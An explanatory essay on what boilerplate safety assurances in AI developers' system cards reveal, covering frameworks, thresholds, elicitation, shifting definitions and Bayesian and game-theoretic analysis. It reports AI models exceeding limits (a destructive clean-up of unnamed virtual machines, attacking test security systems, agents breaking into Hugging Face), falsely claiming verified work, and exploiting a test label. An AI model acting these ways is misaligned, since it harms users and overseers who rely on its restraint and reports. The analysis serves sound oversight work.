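# What formulaic safety assurances from AI developers tell outsiders

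## What the assurances are and where they appear

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a document with each major release that reports how they tested the model and how dangerous they judge it to be. Most call it a system card or a model card. A sentence or two near the front usually states that the model's risk is acceptable, absent or under control. That statement is a safety assurance. It is formulaic, or boilerplate, when its wording barely changes from one release to the next or from one company to another.

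When developers assess catastrophic risks, they mainly test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or take over the work of AI research. Few outsiders can repeat those tests, so a journalist, a civil servant or a company choosing a supplier has to rely on what the developer wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 runs to more than 240 pages. A reader in a hurry will stop at the executive summary, which states in half a sentence that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations".

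### From model cards to safety frameworks

Model cards were originally much shorter than they are now. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a one-to-two-page record of its intended uses, the uses it was unsuitable for, and its measured performance, broken down by such things as age, sex and skin type. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-recognition systems already in use made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The paper's two sample cards describe a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments.

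Nothing in that template calls for a verdict on whether the model is safe to release. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, notes that the template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments.

The verdict came from a different kind of document, the safety framework, in which a developer publishes its rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its publisher METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such rules. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. Companies revise their frameworks often.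 The version list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page starts with 1.0 on 17 May 2024 and had reached 3.1 by 17 April 2026.

The twelve frameworks have less in common than their titles suggest. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven included a commitment to test models at their full strength. So a statement that a model is safe "under our framework" can refer to rather different promises, depending on the company.

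Once a company had a framework, it needed somewhere to report how each new model measured up, and the card was the obvious place. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI assesses the model under its own framework for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Google, though, publishes its framework results in a separate report. Cards also still serve their older purpose of describing what a model can do. SpaceXAI, xAI's name since its merger with SpaceX, said the main aim of its Grok 4.6 card was to set out the model's capabilities, "to indicate where this model is most useful". A company can therefore describe its product and report on its safety in the same document.

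### From test to published sentence

A framework is built around thresholds, which are the levels of capability or risk at which the developer's rules require stronger precautions. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. For example, a model reaches the first cybersecurity level when it can give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

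No test measures that directly. Developers instead rely on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or something close to it, and they often set a cut-off score for each test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of three models, shows how this works in biology. One test has 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The test's makers gave it to 36 expert virologists, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its cut-off at 31%, roughly the experts' 80th percentile, and the largest model, Sol, scored 55.5%. The models passed the cut-off on three of the four tests for the "High" level, and OpenAI decided to treat them as High, which under its framework means they need safeguards before release. None of the models reached the cut-off on any of three harder tests for the next level, "Critical".

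A score also depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes giving the model tools, improving the prompts, allowing repeated attempts and removing refusals. Removing refusals matters because a model that declines to answer a dangerous question can look the same as one that does not know the answer. OpenAI reports an example from a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, where the earlier model GPT-5.4 fell below the 80% cut-off when refusals counted as failures (65%) and above it when they counted as correct answers (83.8%).

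For Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), testers also ran a "helpful-only" variant, a copy of the model without the training to refuse, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Even careful elicitation can miss capabilities. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound because further training, longer runs or different tools might bring out more than its testers saw.

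If a model is past a threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, the case for release depends on safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harm that the model is capable of causing. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to refuse certain requests and added automated monitors that can block an answer while the model is still producing it. For the two larger models, some monitors track internal activity as well as text. Other systems scan for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for users it has vetted.

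Turning this evidence into a verdict takes a good deal of judgement. Amazon acknowledges in its framework that one evaluation will usually not be enough to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, for example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set but none of 13 in a newer set. That was enough to cross an "alert threshold", a lower line that serves as an early warning, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level (CCL). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the company calls its method a "holistic, expert-led decision".

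The developer's own people make the decision. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group uses an internal Safeguards Report to make a recommendation, and the company then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The public card only summarizes that report, because some details could help attackers.

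Third-party evaluators (organisations other than the developer that test a model or review the argument about its risk) often contribute evidence, but they seldom control the outcome. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the latest version of the company's framework, credits the company with real improvements but finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". The company that writes the assurance has therefore usually also set the threshold, chosen most of the tests and judged the results.

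### Five assurances side by side

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) ends by calling Amazon's model safe, with no qualifying adjective. This is the plainest of the five assurances quoted below, which all appeared within about eight months of each other.

| Developer and model | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | "did not reach any of our FSF CCLs"; "acceptable for deployment" |
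| Amazon (Krishna and colleagues), Nova 2.0 Lite | January 2026 | "safe for public release in accordance with" the company's framework |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations" |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | safeguards "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks" |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | mitigations "reduce residual risk across all domains to 'moderate or lower'" |

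Apart from Google's abbreviations, the assurances are nearly interchangeable between companies. The key word is an adjective or adverb without a number, and the standard is the company's own framework or mitigations. Meta also repeats its phrase in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers another model in the same family, while its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has "acceptable levels of residual risks".

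These sentences are more alike than the situations they describe. Google DeepMind judged its model to be below every threshold. OpenAI judged its models to be above the threshold in two fields and relied on safeguards. For Amazon, an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran a study with nearly 800 participants and placed the model below the overall threshold for weapons, but found that it gave meaningful help with the technical side of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring. Krishna and colleagues report the study and Amazon's response in the body of their paper, but almost the only trace of either in the conclusion is their description of the safeguards as "reinforced".

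### Public relations, or a norm worth keeping

These assurances are easy to dismiss as public relations, because the company is selling the product it vouches for. It also would not normally release a model it had judged unacceptable, so readers of release documents see only favourable verdicts. Close readers have complained that the documents are thin and repetitive. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* noted that Google had run its framework tests on that model but offered only a quick summary, mostly "nothing to see here". In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz had the opposite problem with Anthropic's card for those two models, which had grown to 319 pages. He had already been through "very similar documents" for three earlier models, and told his readers that he would skim the parts that had not changed much.

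However, developers might never have published these documents. The first frameworks were voluntary, and a company could stay silent with few consequences, though the law has since changed that for some developers. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI's card for the model is dated 20 August. Other developers published even less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the documents of eight developers in November 2025. It found no mention of tests for cyberattacks, automated AI research or scheming in the documents of three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported on automated AI research.

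When developers publish at length, some of what they disclose is unflattering. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during internal use, ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that the user had never named. In another case, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. OpenAI also reports that the model itself responds slightly less safely than GPT-5.5 to dangerous biology requests. Outsiders would have had little chance of learning any of this if the company had published only a press release. The complaint about repetition also depends on having several long cards to compare.

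This is a good defence of the documents but a weaker one of the assurance, because a company can fill hundreds of pages with honest results and still open with a sentence it would have written whatever the results were. The sentence is informative only if the developer would probably have written something different had the facts been different.

A formulaic assurance can still be informative if the developer would have written something different after a worse result. A radiologist may write "no fracture" on most reports, but the phrase tells patients something because the radiologist writes something else when a bone is broken. Even an original, carefully worded assurance can be uninformative if the company would have written something equally reassuring about a worse result.

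Developers do seem to have other phrases for less reassuring findings. Google DeepMind has a set wording for doubtful cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". It says it initially could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but after further analysis it decided that the model had not. Anthropic went further and published a worse verdict than before in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low rather than very low", citing the recent disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

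## Establishing what the sentence claims

"Catastrophic risks remain low" is hard to contradict because outsiders do not know what level of risk the company would count as low. A reader has to work out what could prove an assurance false before deciding whether to believe it.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive claims from normative ones. A descriptive claim reports that a model got a certain score on a certain test. A normative claim adds that the model is safe enough, or that its safeguards are adequate. An outsider with the right materials could repeat the test. A verdict such as "low risk" can't be reproduced in this way, so the reader has to find the descriptive claims behind it and ask whether they support it.

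### Five claims that sound alike

The simplest assurance is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets that threshold at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One solid demonstration would refute the claim, such as internal records showing that researchers had gained that much. Failed attempts to demonstrate the capability prove less, because the next tester may have better tools.

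A company may instead announce that it cannot rule a capability out and will take precautions. OpenAI did this on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High, in its unreleased model Astra. That statement is about what the company knows, so it can be true whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Outsiders can check only the precautions. OpenAI announced that it was monitoring all agentic uses of Astra, so evidence of an unmonitored use would have shown the assurance to be false.

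Blanket precautions are even less informative. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level. If a company treats every model that way, readers can't learn anything about a particular model from the label.

By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had more evidence about Astra and made a different claim. It declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A single jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) would not refute this claim, because other layers of protection might still hold. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one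 set of jailbreak tests, and OpenAI released it despite the other 8.5%. A repeatable way through all the layers would refute the claim if it let an attacker build a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a well-protected critical system. So would theft of the model, since the thief could run it without the company's filters.

A claim that overall risk is low is much harder to refute. A year without a disaster is compatible with either a low risk or a fairly high one, and even a disaster could be bad luck. The claim becomes testable only if the company attaches a number to "low" or lists the facts it relies on, so that outsiders can notice if one turns out to be wrong. Anthropic partly did this when it linked specific incidents to its change from "very low" to "low".

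A company can also claim that a model adds no risk beyond that of existing models. To refute this, someone would have to find a harmful task that the new model can do and the existing ones cannot. The result depends heavily on which models the company chose for comparison. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Its Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. A sentence about safeguards can therefore include an unstated comparison with other companies' systems, and it may become easier to justify if those companies become less careful.

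One system card often contains several of these claims. Astra's card relies on safeguards for cybersecurity, treats the model as High in biology as a precaution, and claims that the model lacks capability in self-improvement. Readers should therefore identify the claim for each danger separately.

### The change in mid-2025

Until 2025, the leading developers mostly relied on the claim that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence until then. By late summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their strongest models might give dangerous help in biology. They now had to argue that their safeguards would prevent it.

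Readers should therefore expect different evidence for each claim. To support "the model cannot", a developer needs hard tests and serious attempts to draw out the capability. To support "the safeguards hold", it needs evidence about a whole system: how often the filters catch harmful requests, whether they run on every product, and how well the company protects the model's weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Evidence about one part of this system can't replace evidence about another. For example, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, but that search could not show whether someone could steal the model's weights.

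Evidence about safeguards can also go out of date quickly, because the company can change its filters at any time and attackers keep learning how to get around them. Better tools can also draw more capability out of a finished model, but the model itself stays the same.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should report tests both with and without safeguards. They gave four models a set of chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%, so a report on knowledge alone would have made the two look equally risky. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% but got only about 45% of the mild questions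 right, so a report on refusals alone would not have shown that anyone who found a way around them would get much more help from o1 than from Gemini.

### Which model, and under what conditions

Even a clear claim applies only to a particular model in a particular set-up. Testers often work with an earlier or modified copy. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Companies also extend results from one model to another. OpenAI ruled out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Sol, then applied the same verdict to the smaller Terra and Luna because they did worse on related tests. This inference is reasonable, but a smaller model is not always weaker, and Terra scored higher than Sol on one of the biology tests in the same card.

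The product can also change after the card appears. On 29 September 2026, almost four weeks after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that runs constantly has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot, so readers need to know which tests OpenAI ran on dots and which it carried over.

The meaning of a test result also depends on whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI tested whether models working on a hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers' requests pass through, so the 56% is evidence of Sol's tendencies, not of how often the public product misbehaves. The exploit-writing scores in the same document come from a version of Astra with access that OpenAI gives to cybersecurity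 defenders but not to ordinary users.

Small details of a test can change what its result means. OpenAI based its verdict on Sol partly on the model's failure to produce working exploits of critical severity "in standard configurations". The phrase could refer to the settings of the software under attack or to the testers' set-up. Such details mattered in Astra's tests, where the model took 29 hours to break into a web browser, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. If the testers had stopped at the first build, their result would have applied only to a browser weaker than the one people use.

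Finally, many assurances cover the public product but not the models that the company uses or tests internally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented this. Even if they would have, that offers little reassurance if they were not in place during the test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered all internal runs in which models used tools. The company has since extended the monitoring, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes its safeguards for research, internal use and public release separately.

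A reader can use these qualifiers to rewrite an assurance. OpenAI's assurance for GPT-5.6 was that the models "do not reach our risk framework's highest level". A version specific enough to be proved false would be "In OpenAI's tests before July 2026, Sol, working for days with a large amount of computing power, did not turn any flaw it found in a chosen set of well-protected programs into a complete attack." This claim is much narrower. It does not cover Terra, Luna, other software or attackers with better methods, and it leaves open whether Sol met the definition of Critical.

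### "Many", "hardened" and "all severity levels"

A reader can't get from the narrow sentence back to the verdict without knowing what "Critical" means. OpenAI defines High cyber capability as removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

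A model can reach Critical in two ways. It could, without human help, find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real ...". Or it could devise new kinds of attack and carry them out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack.

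Almost every important word leaves room for judgement:

| Wording | A demanding reading | An easier reading |
|---|---|---|
| "removes existing bottlenecks" (High) | Attackers no longer need skilled people | Attackers need fewer skilled people |
| "reasonably hardened" (High) | A large firm with a good security team | Any organisation that installs its updates |
| "operationally relevant" (High) | Flaws that open the way into valuable targets | Any flaw in software that people use |
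| "many" (Critical) | Dozens of unrelated systems | Three or four |
| "hardened" (Critical) | Every available protection is on | The normal, up-to-date release |
| "critical systems" (Critical) | Power grids, hospitals and banks | The browsers and operating systems they use |
| "all severity levels" (Critical) | Mild to severe exploits in each system | The full range across all systems together |
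| "without human intervention" (Critical) | Nobody steps in after the first instruction | People may supervise and restart the model |

These choices could have changed the verdict on Astra. In tests where OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but gave no ideas, it broke into a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, including attacks through previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

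OpenAI classified the model as Critical. A company that wanted a lower rating could have cited Irregular's results and argued that the successes did not amount to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter reading, because the definition did not require it and the framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment".

The company's plain-language summary is looser than the definition. It describes Astra as able to exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". It omits "all severity levels" and "critical", and its wording allows for a person to step in occasionally. The reader should compare the evidence with the full definition.

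### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Vague wording is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons and supporting quotations for each company's score on each criterion. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

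Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 54%, triple the median of 18%. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but the field's age cannot explain that gap, because at least one competitor had already written down each of the better commitments.

Copying competitors would help least with risk analysis and evaluation, the part that matters most for interpreting an assurance. It includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The imaginary company would score only 39% on this part, compared with 75% on governance. Every real company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most also used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

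The study's scores involve judgement, and they measure written commitments rather than behaviour, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. But when a company says that a model is safe "under our framework", outsiders can hold it only to its written commitments.

### Thresholds that move

A precise threshold helps only if the reader knows which version applies, because "did not reach the level" means something different once the developer changes the definition. In early 2025, a model reached Google DeepMind's first cybersecurity level if it could cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. By the Gemini 3 Pro report that November, the company had replaced the factor of ten with the phrase "at severe scale". The new wording is closer to what people care about, but it drops a number that outsiders could measure against.

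In May 2025, just before Anthropic had to meet a stricter security standard for the first time, it narrowed what the standard covered but kept the name. The standard no longer covered model theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Revisions can also tighten a policy. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic's April 2026 version commits the company to publishing risk reports with minimal redactions and giving private versions to outside reviewers.

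OpenAI's response to Astra shows how interpretation can change a rule. Under the 2025 framework, the company was to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused work that did not meet its new security controls and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the 2025 definitions, and then released it.

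OpenAI could argue that it followed the rule because it specified the necessary safeguards as it went. A critic could answer that OpenAI had turned "halt" into "slow down". The framework does not settle the matter, because OpenAI had not decided in advance what safeguards a Critical model would need.

Companies can also change the tests without changing the definition. OpenAI used a test called VulnLMP to help rule out Critical for GPT-5.6 in July, then retired it before publishing its verdict on Astra in September. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible updates from weaker standards. OpenAI's 2025 framework does have a change log, which records, for example, that the company moved persuasion out of the framework. Later statements that a model is below every threshold therefore no longer cover persuasion.

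### The case against exact thresholds

Developers can reasonably reply that any exact thresholds they set now would probably be wrong. OpenAI calls it "difficult" to set cut-offs for three of its new biology tests and expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more.

One of the company's older tests supports the point. It asked models to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from sets of five candidates, with 30% as the cut-off. The company later discovered that some versions of the model had inferred from the label "single_true" in the test's settings that each set contained only one correct answer. A rule that permanently tied release decisions to that 30% would have relied on a faulty test. Stelling and colleagues also accept that flexible wording may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

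This is a good reason to revise numbers but a weaker reason not to publish any. For the three new tests, OpenAI published provisional cut-offs and the scores, and said it had surveyed 14 outside experts. On a test of predicting which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, Astra scored 0.42 and its helpful-only version 0.45, against a cut-off of 0.75. Outsiders can dispute that cut-off now, and they will notice if the company raises it later. OpenAI could do the same for "many" by publishing a provisional number of systems and changing it openly if it proved wrong.

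Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that researchers who cannot show their evidence even to confidential reviewers may still describe it in a paper, but should not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. Developers could follow a similar rule in system cards. A company that cannot yet define "sufficient" could report what its safeguards blocked and what got through, without calling them sufficient.

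## Working out how far the sentence should move a reader

Suppose a reader has narrowed an assurance down to a claim that could be false, such as that a model is below its developer's threshold for cyberattacks. How far the assurance should change the reader's mind depends on how likely the developer would have been to publish it if the model were past the threshold.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) takes a similar approach to everything AI developers do that outsiders read as a signal. It considers how a community uses a signal as well as what the words mean.

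### The likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new models, a reader who knows equally little about each one expects 200 to be past the threshold. This starting estimate of 20% is the prior. Developers publish the reassuring sentence about 760 (95%) of the 800 models that are not past the threshold. For the other 40, they raise a false alarm or act cautiously.

If developers would also publish the sentence about 70% of the dangerous models, it will appear on another 140, bringing the total to 900. Of those 900 models, 15.6% are past the threshold. If developers would publish it about only 10% of the dangerous models, it will appear on 780 models, of which 20, or 2.6%, are past the threshold. The sentence can therefore leave a reader almost as worried as before or remove most of the worry, depending on how often developers would publish it about dangerous models.

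The general rule uses odds. Let q be the chance of the sentence if the model is past the threshold, and s the chance of it if the model is not. The likelihood ratio is q divided by s, and Bayes' rule gives:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (q / s)

A prior of 20% is equivalent to odds of 0.25. With s at 0.95 and q at 0.70, the ratio q/s is about 0.74. Multiplying the odds by this ratio lowers them to about 0.18, which is equivalent to the 15.6% probability above. A ratio of 1 would leave the reader's estimate unchanged.

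A developer can end up publishing the sentence about a dangerous model in two ways. Its testing may fail to detect the problem, in which case it believes what it writes. The chance of this is the miss rate, m. Or the testing may detect the problem and the developer may publish the sentence anyway. The chance of that, once the problem has come to light, is the misreport rate, r. Together they give:

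q = m + (1 − m)r

The misreporting rate is multiplied by (1 − m) because a developer can only misreport a problem it has found. If testing misses half of dangerous models and the developer misreports 40% of those it catches, q is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.70. A developer that never misreports but whose tests miss 70% of dangerous models would have the same q. To lower q to 0.10, a developer needs both good tests and honest reporting.

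The table shows the chance that a model is past the threshold after a reader has seen the sentence, again with a prior of 20% and s at 0.95.

| | Never misreports (r = 0) | Misreports a fifth (r = 0.2) | Misreports half (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests miss 5% (m = 0.05) | 1.3% | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Tests miss 30% (m = 0.3) | 7.3% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| Tests miss 60% (m = 0.6) | 13.6% | 15.2% | 17.4% |

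If the tests are weak, complete honesty lowers the figure only from 17.4% to 13.6%. People who argue about whether a company is sincere may therefore be arguing about the less important number. The next check is to examine the tests in order to estimate m.

In practice the two rates are not independent. A company that would rather not find a problem can choose an easy test, which raises m and spares it from deciding whether to misreport. Misreporting also doesn't have to involve lying. If a company's testers find something alarming and its executives settle on the easiest reading of "many hardened systems", the effect on readers is the same as if the executives had lied.

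The result also depends on the reader's prior. With q at 0.70, a reader who started at 50% ends at 42%, and one who started at 5% ends at 3.7%, so readers who agree about the developer can still disagree about the model. The prior has to come from evidence other than the assurance, such as public test scores or other companies' statements about similar models. If a rival has just classified a comparable model as past its own threshold, a prior of 20% may be too low.

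Caution changes both q and s. Suppose a cautious company treats 40% of its harmless models as dangerous but gives the reassuring sentence to only 2% of the dangerous ones. If a reader starts with a 20% probability that a model is dangerous, the reassurance lowers it to 0.8%. However, the company's warnings are weaker evidence, because only 38% of the models it warns about are past the threshold.

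The same calculation works for a claim about safeguards, with "the safeguards would fail" in place of "the model is past the threshold". In either case, the reader should count the sentence only once, even if it appears in the system card, the press release and ten news articles, because all twelve rest on the same tests and the same decision.

### What constant wording can carry

Information theory puts a limit on how much anyone can learn from a sentence that rarely changes. It measures information in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely messages carry more information.

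If a company attaches the reassuring sentence to 95% of its releases and a contrary message to the rest, the reassuring sentence carries 0.07 bits of information and the contrary message carries 4.3 bits. Knowing which message the company sent therefore tells a reader at most 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.3, or 0.29 bits, per release on average.

Readers usually learn less than the limit, because some of the variation comes from errors. In the example with 1,000 models, the reader starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a given model is past the threshold. The developer's messages remove an average of 0.44 bits when q is 0.10, but only 0.06 bits when q is 0.70.

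The absence of the reassuring sentence moves a reader much further than its presence. With q at 0.70, its presence lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to 15.6%, while its absence raises it to 60%. With q at 0.10, its absence raises the estimate to 82%. It therefore makes sense to spend more time on the one card with different wording than on the nineteen that match.

An assurance can be informative even if its wording rarely changes. Suppose 95% of models are below the threshold, and a perfectly honest developer with perfect tests reports on them. It will publish the same sentence 95% of the time because that is how often the result is the same. Its messages carry only 0.29 bits of information on average, but they remove all of readers' uncertainty, which was also only 0.29 bits. To tell this developer from one that always publishes the sentence, a reader needs a case where a model was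 not below the threshold.

A developer can also keep giving the same assurance, word for word, by changing the model until it passes the tests. *nostalgebraist's shortform*, a collection of short posts, raised this problem with Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. According to the card, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. nostalgebraist inferred an unstated rule that Anthropic keeps training until a snapshot passes enough tests, then releases it. Any model released under such a rule will pass most of the tests, whether or not the training removed the underlying problem.

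Suppose a dangerous snapshot has a 20% chance of passing, and a company tests up to five snapshots, adjusting the model between tests without making it any less dangerous. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one snapshot passes within five tests is 67%. A developer could do this in good faith. Retraining may also fix the problem, as intended, so a reader would want results from a test that the company did not use during training.

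### When talk costs nothing

The misreport rate depends on what the developer gains and loses by telling the truth. Much of an executive summary is close to what economists call cheap talk, which is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check.

Cheap talk can always fail to convey any information, an outcome Wolitzky (2024) calls "babbling" in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory. If readers ignore the sentence, the developer has no reason to make it depend on the facts, and if it does not depend on the facts, readers are right to ignore it. In some situations no better outcome exists, such as when the speaker wants the listener to choose "yes" over "no" whatever the truth. A company that wanted permission to release every model, however dangerous, would be in that position, and no choice of words could make its assurances credible.

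Real developers have some interest in the truth, since a disaster would hurt them too. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when the interests of speaker and listener overlap but do not match, the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into. The closer their interests are, the more the listener can learn.

Their best-known example uses exact numbers and is easy to adapt. A developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator does not, and considers every value equally likely. The regulator decides how much freedom the developer has to release the model, and wants that amount to equal the model's safety. The developer wants the same amount plus a fixed extra, b, called its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal.

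Suppose the company can say "unsafe" or "safe", and switches from one to the other at some level t. A regulator who hears "unsafe" knows that the truth lies between 0 and t, so it chooses the midpoint, t/2. After "safe" it chooses (1 + t)/2. A company whose model is exactly at t must be indifferent between the two, or it would move the boundary. Its ideal, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's two choices:

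t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], so t = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3. The regulator allows 0.15 after "unsafe" and 0.65 after "safe". A company whose model is at the boundary would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. With a bias of 0.2, the boundary falls to 0.1, so the company calls 90% of possible models "safe". Once the bias reaches 0.25, the boundary is zero, so the company calls every model "safe" and the regulator learns nothing.

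When the bias is small, the company can use more than two grades, but each grade is wider than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 0.01, it can use up to seven grades, with the lowest covering about 2% of the scale and the highest about 26%. In this model, then, even a slightly biased company's reassurances are much less precise than its warnings. The regulator isn't misled, because it knows how wide the top grade is, but a reader who takes "safe" to mean "near 1" would be misled.

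The game's lesson for real assurances is that a wider gap between a company's interests and the public's makes reassuring words cover more cases, and commercial pressure to release widens that gap. The limit of 0.25 does not carry over to AI companies, because nobody can measure a developer's bias on this scale and the limit depends on the details of the game. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) changes one detail by letting messages occasionally go astray, and some information can then get through at any bias below 0.5.

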